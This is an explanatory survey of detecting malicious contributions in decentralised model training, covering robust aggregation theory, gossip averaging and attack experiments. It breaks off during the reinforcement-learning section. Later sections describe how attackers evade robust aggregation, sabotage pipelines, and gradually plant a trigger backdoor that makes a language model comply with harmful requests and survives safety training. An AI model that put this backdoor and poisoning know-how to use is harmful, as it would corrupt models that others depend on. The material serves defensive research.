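# Detecting tampered or malicious contributions in decentralised machine learning

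## How decentralised training works and where false contributions enter

Decentralised machine learning trains or runs a single model on computers that belong to many independent people and organisations, usually over the ordinary internet. It lets volunteers, universities and small companies pool hardware for work that large firms do in their own data centres. But each participant depends on numbers that strangers have computed on machines nobody else can inspect. Those numbers may be wrong because of a hardware fault, or because somebody wanted to save effort, damage the model or insert hidden behaviour into it. The owner of a data centre can investigate such errors, but a decentralised project has no such owner, or has one with limited powers, so the participants need other ways to detect them.

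### One training step

A neural network is a series of layers of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Large language models have billions of them. Training repeats the same step many times. In the forward pass, the network turns a batch of examples into predictions, with each layer passing its intermediate numbers, called activations, to the next. A loss function then measures the gap between the predictions and the correct answers as a single number, the loss. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased. The update then moves each parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient, to reduce the loss.

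Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ × x. If θ = 2, x = 3 and the correct answer is 9, the prediction is 6, the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9, and the gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a step size of 0.01, θ becomes 2.18 and the loss on this example falls to about 6.05. A participant who reported +18 instead would push θ down to 1.82 and the loss up to about 12.5. In a real model, the gradient would contain billions of numbers, and this wrong sign would affect only one of them.

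### Splitting the work by data

Under data parallelism, every participant trains a complete copy of the model on a different portion of the data, then averages results with the others to keep the copies alike. The textbook version averages gradients after every batch, which is impractical on a home connection. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a batch takes 4 seconds to compute and 60 seconds to synchronise, so processors spend only 6.25% of their time computing. If participants train alone for 500 steps, about 33 minutes, before synchronising, that share rises to over 97%.

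What participant r sends is then an update Δᵣ: the parameters after those steps minus the shared parameters θ at the start. With R participants the plain rule is

θ_new = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

and Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a compressed form of it to train a model with 72 billion parameters.

The other participants see only the update, not the data that produced it or whether any training took place. A plain average also gives no protection against large values. If nine participants propose +1 for a parameter and a tenth sends −19, the average is −1 and the parameter moves the wrong way. Robust aggregation replaces the average with rules that limit the influence of such outliers. When participants synchronise infrequently, confirming an update by recomputing it takes more computation, because the checker must repeat hundreds of steps instead of one.

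### Splitting the work by layers

A model with hundreds of billions of parameters does not fit on a home computer, so pipeline parallelism cuts it into stages of consecutive layers and gives each participant one stage. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinating program, called a trainer, sends a batch to a machine holding the first stage, receives activations back, passes them to a machine holding the next stage, and so on until the last stage computes the loss. The gradients of the activations then travel the same route in reverse. Parameters and their gradients stay on the machine that holds the stage, except that machines holding copies of the same stage average their weights from time to time.

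A participant can therefore falsify activations on the forward pass, activation gradients on the backward pass, and weights when the copies of a stage are averaged. The first two are harder to check than a false update under data parallelism, which can be compared with other participants' updates. A false activation goes straight into the next participant's computation, and because each copy of a stage works on a different batch, there is no second result to compare it with unless someone repeats the work. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, also point out that an error too small to notice at an early stage can grow as it passes through later ones, causing a detector to flag an honest machine downstream. Their threat model assumes honest machines at the first and last stages, which handle the user data and compute the loss. Avraham and colleagues likewise kept both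 ends of the pipeline on their own stable cloud machines and let outsiders join only the middle stages.

### Splitting the work by experts

Many large language models contain mixture-of-experts layers, and these offer a natural place to cut. Such a layer holds many sub-networks, the experts, and a small gating network that scores them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Only the K experts with the highest scores process the token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced this sparse design, and *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives the form now in use:

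y = Σ wᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the top K experts

Here x is the input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and wᵢ is its gate weight, which many models rescale so that the K weights add up to 1.

If a layer has four experts with scores 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, and K is 2, it keeps the first two and rescales their scores to 0.75 and 0.25. If expert 1 returns (2, 0) and expert 2 returns (−2, 4), the output is 0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (−2, 4) = (1, 1). If the owner of expert 2 returns (10, −8) instead, the output becomes (4, −2). The gate weight reduces the change to a quarter of its size but does not limit it, because the owner can change expert 2's result by four times the shift they want in the output. A token that the gating network routes to experts 1 and 3 is unaffected.

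Real models have many more experts. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2. The open-weight models in *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) send each token to 6 or 8 experts. The experts hold more than 90% of these models' weights, so distributing them to strangers gives away most of the model.

In *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) proposed placing experts on volunteers' computers and argued that one malicious expert would affect only the small fraction of inputs that pass through it. This is true of individual tokens, but a whole answer is much more likely to involve that expert. With 256 experts, 8 chosen per token and perfectly even routing, each expert handles one token in 32. If routing were also independent from token to token,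 a 200-token answer would pass through a given expert at least once with a probability of about 99.8%. Real routing depends on subject matter, so this figure is only a rough guide, but a malicious expert in a busy layer will still affect many answers.

Most traffic in this arrangement is experts' inputs and outputs. During training, an expert's owner also receives gradients, returns gradients for the layers before it, and updates the expert's parameters. The owner can falsify the outputs, the returned gradients or the parameter updates. A change to the parameters lasts longest, and it may leave the expert's outputs normal on nearly every input.

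### Splitting the work by generated answers

After a language model has learned from text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the computation. Kryś and colleagues put the ratio of forward to backward passes as high as 1,000 to 1. Participants who generate answers need to send back only text and scores. In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), untrusted contributors generated the answers and trusted machines updated the model.

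A program can confirm that the final answer to a sum is right, which makes text look easier to check than a list of gradients, but the score for that answer affects how the model learns from the whole text. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, gives each answer an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and receives a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, its advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and the update uses that one number to strengthen every token in the answer. The attacks in *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) exploit this. If an answer contains an irrelevant phrase or a line of hostile code but reaches the correct result, it still receives the full reward, and the model learns from all of it. A contributor can also misreport the score, use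 a model that needs less compute than the one assigned, or pick only easy questions. To counter selective picking, Jaghouar and colleagues fixed each contributor's questions by a formula that anyone could recompute.

### What an attacker may want

The crudest attacks aim to ruin the model, and submitting random numbers is enough if nobody filters them out. The damage tends to show up in the loss. A backdoor is meant to stay hidden, so the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. Blagoev and colleagues note that the earliest poisoning attacks aimed to degrade overall performance and that targeted, stealthier attacks came later.

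A free-rider wants payment or credit for work it hasn't done, and may have no wish to harm the model. Long answers take more compute to generate than short ones, so Jaghouar and colleagues had to guard against contributors who cut answers off early. Free-riding and sabotage overlap in practice, because a participant who sends a block of zeros instead of activations both saves electricity and harms training.

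A participant can follow every instruction and still try to steal data by reconstructing other people's training examples from the updates or activations that pass through it. Checks on contributions can't detect this because the participant sends nothing false. The usual defence is to hide the updates, but this also hides them from anyone looking for tampering.

### What a check can establish

A validator can check whether a participant carried out the assigned computation by repeating some of the work and comparing the results, or by requiring a proof. This catches most free-riding, but it does not catch a participant who does the computation correctly on poisoned data, unless the check also covers where the data came from.

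A validator might test whether a contribution helps the model by measuring the loss on a few examples before and after applying the update. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) contrasts its own scheme, which pays participants according to the usefulness of what they send, with earlier verification work, which tried to ensure that they had performed an exact prescribed computation. Checking usefulness and checking the computation can give different results. An honest update from an unlucky batch may raise the loss on the validator's examples, and an update copied from a participant who did the work will lower it.

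Whether the result is free of hidden behaviour is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because the validator does not know the trigger and ordinary test examples are unlikely to contain it. The poisoned answers of Blagoev and colleagues pass any usefulness test that checks only the reward. Much confusion about "verified" training comes from treating evidence on one of these questions as an answer to another.

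### How central is the authority?

In the usual form of federated learning, participants keep their data on their own machines and send updates to a server, which averages them. Whoever runs the server can filter updates or expel a participant. Peer-to-peer averaging removes the server, and each participant averages with a few neighbours. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites proofs that such training still converges when the pattern of connections changes during training. Detection is harder without a server because no participant sees every update, and a malicious one can send different updates to different neighbours. In *Sharing is Caring* (2025), a scheme for reinforcement learning, participants exchange answers, but each keeps a separate model and filters the answers it receives.

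In a third arrangement, validators check the contributions, and a blockchain is used to coordinate the validators and pay contributors. Anyone may be able to join, but participants still have to trust the validators, who decide whose work counts.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish algorithmic centralisation, where synchronisation runs through one server, from operational centralisation, where one organisation assigns and monitors the work. In 2025 they found no training protocol that avoided both. A year later, Agora let strangers contribute, but a single service, the Authorizer, decided whom to admit, and only the operator's machines computed the averages. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized". INTELLECT-2 also had a central orchestrator, as well as trusted trainers and validators. It is therefore useful to know which party must be honest for a given detection method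 to work.

### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

Hash functions and digital signatures recur in these systems. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and in practice nobody can find a second file that gives the same string. Contributors to INTELLECT-2 hashed the model weights they had downloaded and compared the result with a published value to detect any alteration in transit. To make a digital signature, the owner signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The Authorizer in Agora signs a credential for each participant it admits, so participants can later recognise one another without contacting the Authorizer.

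*Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes a blockchain as a shared ledger of signed transactions grouped into blocks. Each block carries a cryptographic link to the one before, and many computers keep copies, so a later change to an old entry is easy to spot. Anyone can add entries to a permissionless ledger, while permissioned ledgers restrict who may take part.

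Hashes, signatures and ledger records do not guarantee that an entry is true. A poisoned update has a valid hash, and its sender can sign and record it like any other. In INTELLECT-2, the ledger entry for a new file of answers only prompted the validators to begin their own checks. Route Fifty's *Blockchain 101* (2018), reporting on the NIST guide, lists questions for prospective users, including how they will detect false data at the point of entry.

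## What theory proves about tolerating malicious participants

Most of the theory on false contributions concerns data-parallel training, where participants send updates to a whole model. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, through a fault or malice, and possibly in coordination with others. Most of the theorems bound the damage that can get past robust aggregation when nobody knows which updates are false, and few deal with identifying who sent them.

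### One false value among ten

Suppose ten participants each propose a change to one parameter. Nine are honest and propose 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, which average 1.0. If the tenth sends x, the plain average of all ten is (9 + x) / 10, so the tenth participant can choose the result. To make the average −50, it sends −509. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally that if a server combines updates using any fixed, non-zero weights, one participant who knows the others' updates can force any outcome.

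The median of ten numbers is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth in order. With −509 in the list, these are 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is 0.95. If the attacker sends +509 instead, the median is 1.05. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other eight also gives 0.95 and 1.05, and no false value can move either result outside that range. However, the trimmed mean also discards honest data, since it drops the honest 1.4 along with the −509.

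If five of the ten participants send −509, the median falls to about −254. A method's breakdown point is the share of attackers above which it can give no guarantee. With a trusted server, no method can have a breakdown point higher than one half.

### Four rules for whole updates

Let x₁ to xₙ be the updates from n participants, of whom up to f are Byzantine, and let ‖a − b‖ be the straight-line distance between two updates. The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter j separately:

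result_j = median of the n values that the updates hold for parameter j

The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time:

result_j = average of the n − 2f values left after removing the f largest and f smallest

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. It gives each one a score and outputs the update with the lowest:

s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to xᵢ

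The score ignores distant updates because two attackers could exploit a score that covered all of them. One would send an enormous update that drags the overall average far away, and the other would send that average, which would then have the lowest score. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum resists f attackers when 2f + 2 is less than n, provided the honest updates are not too noisy. A variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of keeping only one.

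Centred clipping starts from a guess v, usually the previous round's result, and limits how far each participant can pull away from it:

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

The rule shortens any pull longer than the clipping radius τ to length τ. In the ten-number example, with v = 1 and τ = 0.5, all nine honest values count in full, the −509 counts as a pull of −0.5, and the result is again 0.95. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proposed this rule in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. With many participants, it needs far less computation than Krum, which measures the distance between every pair of contributions.

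### What a robust rule guarantees

In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) use a definition that covers many such rules. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and any group S of n − f of them,

‖result − mean of S‖² ≤ κ × (variance of S)

where the variance is the average squared distance of the group's updates from their own mean. The inequality has to hold for every possible group because the rule cannot know which group is the honest one. If all honest updates are identical, the result must equal them exactly. Otherwise the permitted error grows with their spread, and a smaller κ means a better rule.

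No rule can bring κ down to zero. Suppose one participant proposes −5, eight propose 0 and one proposes +5, and exactly one of the ten is lying. If the liar sent +5, the honest average is −5/9. If the liar sent −5, it is +5/9. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its estimate must be off by at least 5/9 in one of them. The square of 5/9 is one eighth of the variance of the honest proposals, which matches the general lower bound κ ≥ f / (n − 2f).

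The known rules are some way above this floor. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) put Krum's coefficient at no more than 6(n − f) / (n − 2f), which is 6.75 for ten participants and one attacker. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) showed that several bounds the field had considered tight were loose, and gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum. For the same ten participants, its formulas place Krum's best possible coefficient between 0.8 and 6.56, and MultiKrum's between 0.5 and 2.62 when it averages nine updates. The proof for centred clipping is looser still, with a constant of 4,000 that Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to improve, and it covers at most 10% attackers. Such a theorem shows how the error grows with the share of attackers, but it cannot predict the error in a particular run.

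### When honest participants disagree

An attacker can do more harm when honest updates differ more, and they differ partly because participants hold different data. A hospital with unusual patients will send an unusual update, which the server cannot tell from an attack. If the server ignores the update, the model loses valuable data, but accepting it means that an attacker's equally unusual update could also get through.

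*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) turned this argument into a theorem. Let δ be the share of attackers and ζ² the average squared distance between honest participants' gradients and their mean. For any training algorithm, there are problems on which the squared gradient stays at least of order δζ², however long training runs. A well-trained model has a gradient near zero, so this bound limits the model's quality, and the limit gets worse as the share of attackers or the spread of the honest data grows.

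The same work showed that robust rules can reduce accuracy even when there are no attackers. Twenty participants trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, with different digits on different machines and some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. These rules rely on there being a typical participant, and here there wasn't one, so the model learned the common digits but not the rare ones.

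Attackers can do damage by copying an honest participant's update. In the mimic attack, five of 25 participants sent exact copies of one honest participant's update, which gave that participant's data six times its proper weight. Accuracy fell to 37% with Krum and 64% with the median, but stayed at 93% with plain averaging and 92% with centred clipping. Inspecting a copied update on its own cannot expose it, because its contents are genuine. Bucketing, which averages the updates in random pairs before applying the rule, raised accuracy to 53% with Krum and 79% with the median. Pairing halves the variance of the inputs but can double the share that contain a malicious participant's update.

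Differing data also lower the breakdown point. Allouah and colleagues describe the disagreement with two numbers:

average of ‖gradientᵢ − mean gradient‖² ≤ G² + B² × ‖mean gradient‖²

G² measures the disagreement among honest participants that persists when the model is fully trained, and B² measures the disagreement that grows with the mean gradient. A proof shows that no algorithm can give a guarantee once the share of attackers reaches 1 / (2 + B²). This limit is the familiar one half when B is 0 and one third when B is 1. In one test, ten honest participants each held images of a single digit, and four robust aggregation rules all failed to converge once attackers made up more than a quarter of the total.

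If a model is large enough to fit every honest participant's data at once, all their gradients shrink to zero at the same point, so G is zero. Honest updates then agree more and more as training proceeds, which makes attacks easier to detect. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the optimum, provided B² is small compared with 1 divided by the share of attackers. A project can also reduce the differences between honest updates by giving participants random portions of one public corpus, but not if they hold private data they won't share. Noise that participants add for privacy increases the differences again.

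### Small lies that add up

Even participants with identical data send different updates, because each computes its gradient on a different random batch. This noise is enough to hide an attack. In the ten-number example, an attacker who sends 0.9 moves the median to 0.95, as far as one who sends −509 does, but 0.9 would not look suspicious.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that hides within the ordinary variation between honest updates. The corrupt participants all send the same update, which differs slightly from the honest mean in every parameter. Some honest participants lie further out on the same side, so the attackers' value ends up at or near the median. Krum's distance test fails because there are so many parameters. Among a million of them, every honest update is far from the mean in at least a few, whereas the attackers' update is moderately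 close in all of them. Its total distance from the others can therefore be smaller than that of any honest update. The attackers can estimate the mean and the variation from their own machines, without seeing anyone else's data.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a simple network that reached 59.6% accuracy without interference. With 20% of participants corrupt and a shift of one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 66% of its original value under Krum, 52% under Bulyan (a combination of Krum and trimming) and 45% under the trimmed mean. It fell by only 28% under plain averaging, because the honest majority diluted the shift. A single huge value still ruins an average, but a rule that protects against such values can give small, coordinated shifts more influence than averaging would.

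Each shift is harmless alone, but repeating it in the same direction for thousands of rounds causes damage. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in "Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization" that this weakness affects every method that handles each round independently of earlier ones. If the server does not track who sent what, some error remains after any number of rounds, in proportion to the share of attackers and the variance of the gradient noise.

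Their remedy is momentum. Each participant sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

m_new = (1 − β) × gradient + β × m_old

With β = 0.9, momentum averages over roughly the last ten gradients. This cancels most of the random noise in honest gradients but not a steady push in one direction, so honest updates become more alike and malicious ones are harder to hide. If participants have identical data and the aggregation rule is robust, the average squared gradient then tends to zero as the number of rounds T grows, at a rate of about √(σ²(1/n + δ) / T), where σ² is the noise variance, n is the number of participants and δ is the share of attackers. For 100 participants, a 10% share of attackers raises 1/n + δ from 0.01 to 0.11, so, constants aside, training needs about eleven times as many rounds to get as far as it would without attackers. In a CIFAR-10 test with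 25 participants, five of whom used the attack of Baruch and colleagues, centred clipping with momentum nearly matched the accuracy of training without attackers.

### Taking away the server

All these results assume a server that receives every update and applies the rule honestly. Without one, participants can use peer-to-peer averaging, whose standard form is called gossip averaging. In each round, participant i replaces its model with a weighted average:

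xᵢ_new = Σ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over participant i and its neighbours

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and two honest neighbours give each other the same weight. If everyone is honest and the network is connected, repeated rounds bring all copies to the overall average. One malicious neighbour can corrupt this process as easily as it can corrupt a server's average, and the false value then spreads from neighbour to neighbour.

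ClippedGossip, from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* by He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), limits how far each neighbour can pull. In every round, a participant does the following:

1. It computes a gradient on its own data, updates its momentum and takes a training step.
2. It exchanges the resulting model with its neighbours.
3. It subtracts its own model from each one it receives.
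4. It shortens any difference longer than the clipping radius τ to length τ.
5. It multiplies the differences by the neighbours' weights and adds them to its own model.

Suppose a participant's value is 1.0 and its neighbours send 1.2, 0.9 and −509. Each of the four values has weight 1/4, and the clipping threshold τ is 0.3. The neighbours' values differ from the participant's by 0.2, −0.1 and −510, and clipping turns the last difference into −0.3. The new value is 1.0 + (0.2 − 0.1 − 0.3) / 4 = 0.95, whereas plain gossip would give about −126. The participant uses its own model as the reference point because it is the only one it can be sure is honest.

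He and colleagues proved that this procedure brings the average squared gradient down to a level of order

δ_max × ζ² / γ²

Here ζ² is again the spread of honest gradients. The share δ_max is the largest total weight that attackers hold around any one honest participant. It depends little on the number of attackers, since one attacker linked to everybody can send each neighbour different false values, and even a hundred can do almost nothing if their links carry little weight. The spectral gap, γ, measures how well the honest part of the network mixes. A round of plain gossip among honest participants shrinks their disagreement to at most 1 − γ of its former size, so γ is 1 if they are all directly linked and 0 if their network is split into separate pieces.

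Because the bound scales with 1/γ², it grows quickly as the network becomes less well connected. In one experiment, two tightly knit groups shared a single link, and γ was 0.0154. Adding one random link raised γ to 0.0286, which divides the bound by about 3.4. The theorem also applies only if δ_max is at most of order γ². For the single-link network, γ² is about 0.0002, so the theorem tolerates almost no attackers.

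He and his colleagues also proved that no algorithm can protect every badly connected network. In their example, everyone in group A holds 0. Group A has one link to group B and one to an attacker, who pretends to be a group the same size as B. In one case, B holds 0 and the fake group holds 1, so the true average is 0. In the other, B holds 1 and the fake group holds 0, so the true average is 0.5. In both cases, group A sees one neighbouring group with 0 and one with 1, so its estimate of the average must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. The attacker needs only two links, however large the groups are.

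### Why one half becomes one third

In a peer network, a malicious participant can send different values to different neighbours in the same round. Suppose A and B are honest and hold 0 and 1, and C is malicious. C tells A that it holds 0 and tells B that it holds 1. As far as A can tell, B may well be the liar, in which case the honest average is exactly 0 and A must stay at 0. By the same reasoning, B must stay at 1. A and B therefore never get any closer, although honest participants are in the majority. If all three reported to a server, C would have to send a single value each round, and A and B would at least receive the same result.

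The argument works for three equal groups as well as for three individuals, so a fully connected peer network can tolerate attackers only if they make up less than a third of participants. Digital signatures could let A and B compare the two statements that C signed, but He et al. object that this approach needs communication that grows with the square of the number of participants, and that everyone must have an identity known to all the others.

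Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) extended the one-third limit to sparse networks in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*. They call an exchange robust if it leaves honest participants closer, on average, to their true mean than before. Let b be the largest total weight of attackers around any honest participant, and let μ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network. This is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records the links and their weights, and it is low when cutting a few links would split the network. A general guarantee based on these two quantities is possible only if

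2b < μ

In a fully connected network where every link has a weight of 1, μ is the number of honest participants and b is the number of attackers. The condition then means that honest participants must outnumber attackers by more than two to one, which is the same one-third limit. This is a worst-case result, because when the condition fails, there is at least one network with those values of μ and b on which every algorithm fails, but a particular network may tolerate more attackers than the condition allows.

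In the unified analysis, Gaucher and colleagues also dispute the earlier guarantee for ClippedGossip, because it depends on a clipping radius that a participant could calculate only if it knew which neighbours were honest. In their experiments, He and colleagues used a practical substitute that worked well, but no theorem covers it. Gaucher and colleagues offer a rule that sets the radius from the distances to neighbours. If all links have a weight of 1, the radius is the 2b-th largest distance. They prove that the rule works whenever 4b is less than μ, which in a fully connected network means that fewer than one fifth of participants are attackers. Among 100 participants, the theoretical limit is therefore 49 attackers with a trusted server and identical data, 33 in a fully connected peer network, and 19 in that network with the practical rule. Whether any practical rule can close the gap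 between 19 and 33 is an open question.

Repeating the exchange several times between training steps also lowers the error bound, which then contains 1/γ instead of 1/γ². For a network with γ = 0.1, this factor is 10 instead of 100, but each training step needs ten or more exchanges. Few projects that run over home connections could handle that much communication.

### Where the assumptions fail

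Most of these rules need a limit on the number of attackers as an input. The trimmed mean uses it to set how many values to cut, and the rule of Gaucher and colleagues takes b as given. If two of ten participants send −509 and the rule trims only one value from each end, the other −509 stays in and the result is about −63. Setting the limit too high is safer but discards honest contributions. Centred clipping does not need the number of attackers, but its radius should match the spread of honest updates, which the participants do not know either. In a network that anyone can join, nobody can supply these figures with confidence.

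Momentum also depends on fixed identities, because it works by following each participant over time. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the set of attackers can change from round to round, their impossibility result for methods without memory applies to every method. The more serious threat to guarantees that assume an honest majority is the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants. Sixty honest participants in a fully connected peer network can tolerate 29 attackers, so one person with 30 accounts can break the guarantee. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, but that brings back an authority that decides who may join. A paper by He and colleagues treats Sybil attacks as a separate problem and mentions blockchains and proofs of personhood as possible remedies. Public projects often require a deposit for each identity, which makes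 a false majority expensive but not impossible.

In a sparse network, extra accounts matter less than extra links. A thousand invented participants behind a single link together have only the weight of that link. But the attacker in the two-group example also invents a whole group, and needs only two well-placed links to do so.

The convergence proofs also require a smooth loss, meaning that the gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the parameters move. Many neural networks contain functions with kinks, where the gradient can jump, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For these networks, the theorems are only a guide to how training will behave. Even when a neural network's loss is smooth, the theorems guarantee only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small, which may be far from the best model.

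The theory also fits some forms of decentralised training poorly. In the algorithms it covers, participants usually exchange results after every training step, while in large language model projects they may train for hundreds of steps between exchanges. These theorems do not cover pipeline parallelism, though Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a separate convergence theorem for SENTINEL.

### What convergence leaves open about backdoors

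A convergence theorem concerns the average loss on honest participants' data. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in that data, the model's response to the trigger doesn't affect the loss, so a model with the backdoor can satisfy the theorem as well as one without it. The problem is worse in one respect for very large models, because they can often fit the honest data with many different parameter settings. This flexibility allows training to reach an optimum despite attackers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the setting it reaches is free of hidden behaviour. Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors as an open problem in both papers.

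Experiments by Baruch and colleagues show that this gap matters in practice. With 12 of 51 participants corrupt, they trained a model to give a chosen answer whenever a bright square appeared in the corner of an image. On handwritten digits, the trigger worked at least 99.9% of the time under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, and accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it worked between 81% and 95% of the time, and accuracy fell by four to eight points. The same attack worked much less often against plain averaging, succeeding 37% of the time on digits and 7% on CIFAR-10, but a stronger version on digits reached 100% with almost no loss of accuracy.

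## Attack experiments on decentralised training

The first experiments with hidden attacks on shared training used federated learning. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, and separately Bhagoji and colleagues, studied participants who corrupt the shared model through the updates they send. In their review of this history, Blagoev and colleagues describe the defences that developed alongside these attacks. Filters discard updates that are too unlike the others, while clipping and pruning reduce a suspect update's influence. In 2019, Baruch and colleagues got past several such defences by making small, coordinated changes to the attackers' updates.

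Most newer experiments are on language models, where participants in training may exchange activations or written answers instead of updates. Filters that compare updates do not work on these exchanges, so researchers have had to develop new attacks and defences.

### Disrupting a pipeline

Simple attacks work well against pipeline parallelism. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, split language models across six machines, fine-tuned them (trained them further on new text) and made one of the middle machines malicious. The first and last machines, which held the data, stayed honest. In one attack, the malicious machine reversed the sign of the activations it passed forward. In another, it sent random noise instead of gradients on the backward pass. The researchers measured the damage using perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step,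 so lower is better.

When the attacker interfered 70% of the time, the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text rose from 40 to 2,504 under the forward attack and to 788 under the backward attack. Across two models and three collections of text, all twelve attacked runs ended worse than the clean ones, eleven of them at least seven times worse. At an attack rate of 30%, the results were erratic. Perplexity on one collection of web text rose from 53 to 989, yet seven of the twelve attacked runs ended with a better perplexity than the clean run. Lu and colleagues suspect that the clean models had trained for too long and overfitted, memorising their training text and becoming worse at predicting new text. If so, the baseline was poor, and the 30% runs are weak evidence of how much occasional sabotage would harm a well-run project.

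A project would soon notice this kind of damage in its loss, but couldn't tell from the loss which machine caused it. Robust aggregation doesn't help much either, because activations vary more with the training data than gradients do, so an average is a poor guide to what an honest machine would have sent.

As a defence, Lu and colleagues gave each machine a copy of the preceding machine's layers. Each machine runs the preceding machine's input through the copy and checks that the result matches what it received. An attacker could pass this check by inventing an input that would produce the altered output, so every machine also sends its output directly to the machine two places further on, which can then confirm the input. If there is only one attacker, any altered value raises an alarm within the same training step. They established this by logical argument and did not test detection separately.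 This defence requires each machine to hold and run about twice as many layers.

The alarm does not identify which machine is at fault. The machine that raised it may have done so falsely, its predecessor may have sent tampered values, or the machine before that may have sent different values to its two recipients. To narrow the suspects to two, Lu and colleagues pass all traffic through a central server that they assume no attacker can corrupt, and the server then skips both suspects' stages. The scheme therefore needs a trusted party for anything beyond raising an alarm. It also assumes that malicious machines don't cooperate, because a second attacker placed directly after the first could fail to report it. SENTINEL, a later method by Dolatabadi and colleagues, also relies on trusted machines, routing traffic between stages through verifiers.

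### A backdoor from a single stage

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tried to damage a model in a way that could not be detected from the loss. They split a Llama model with 1 billion parameters into four pipeline stages and gave the attacker the second. While the participants fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance, the attacker tried to make it comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger word appeared. Being in the middle of the pipeline, the attacker could not see the users' text or the model's answers, or add examples to the training data.

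The attack is possible because participants usually start from a public model. The attacker can study a private copy in advance and find a change to its own layers that is enough to produce the hidden behaviour in the whole model. During the shared training, the attacker gradually blends this change into those layers.

When Ersoy and colleagues fine-tuned a model without interference, it gave safe answers to about 80% of harmful requests. After the attack, it gave safe answers to only 6% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The loss on held-out finance conversations hardly changed, so anyone monitoring only the training curves would not have noticed the attack.

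Ersoy and colleagues then trained the finished model to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of them. The same safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker had inserted it all at once at the start of training. The safety training used one tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate, so stronger safety training might have removed more of the gradually inserted backdoor too.

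The attacker in this experiment had the advantage of knowing which layers it would hold and having the only copy of its stage. Ersoy and colleagues point out that an attacker without this knowledge could prepare for every possible stage with extra work. In a system such as Agora, averaging with honest copies would pull a false copy back towards them, but it is unknown how much of the backdoor would survive. Ersoy and colleagues tested no defence during training. The duplicated layers of Lu and colleagues might expose the change, but only if the neighbouring machine computed the updates to its copy itself. If that machine took the new weights from the attacker, its copy would also contain the backdoor, and every check would pass.

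### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a malicious participant can corrupt other participants' models even if they share only text. Blagoev and colleagues tested this with four participants, one of whom was malicious and produced a quarter of all answers. The honest participants trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics or programming problems, using 32 questions per round and 12 answers per question. Each experiment lasted 100 rounds, and the results are averages over five repetitions.

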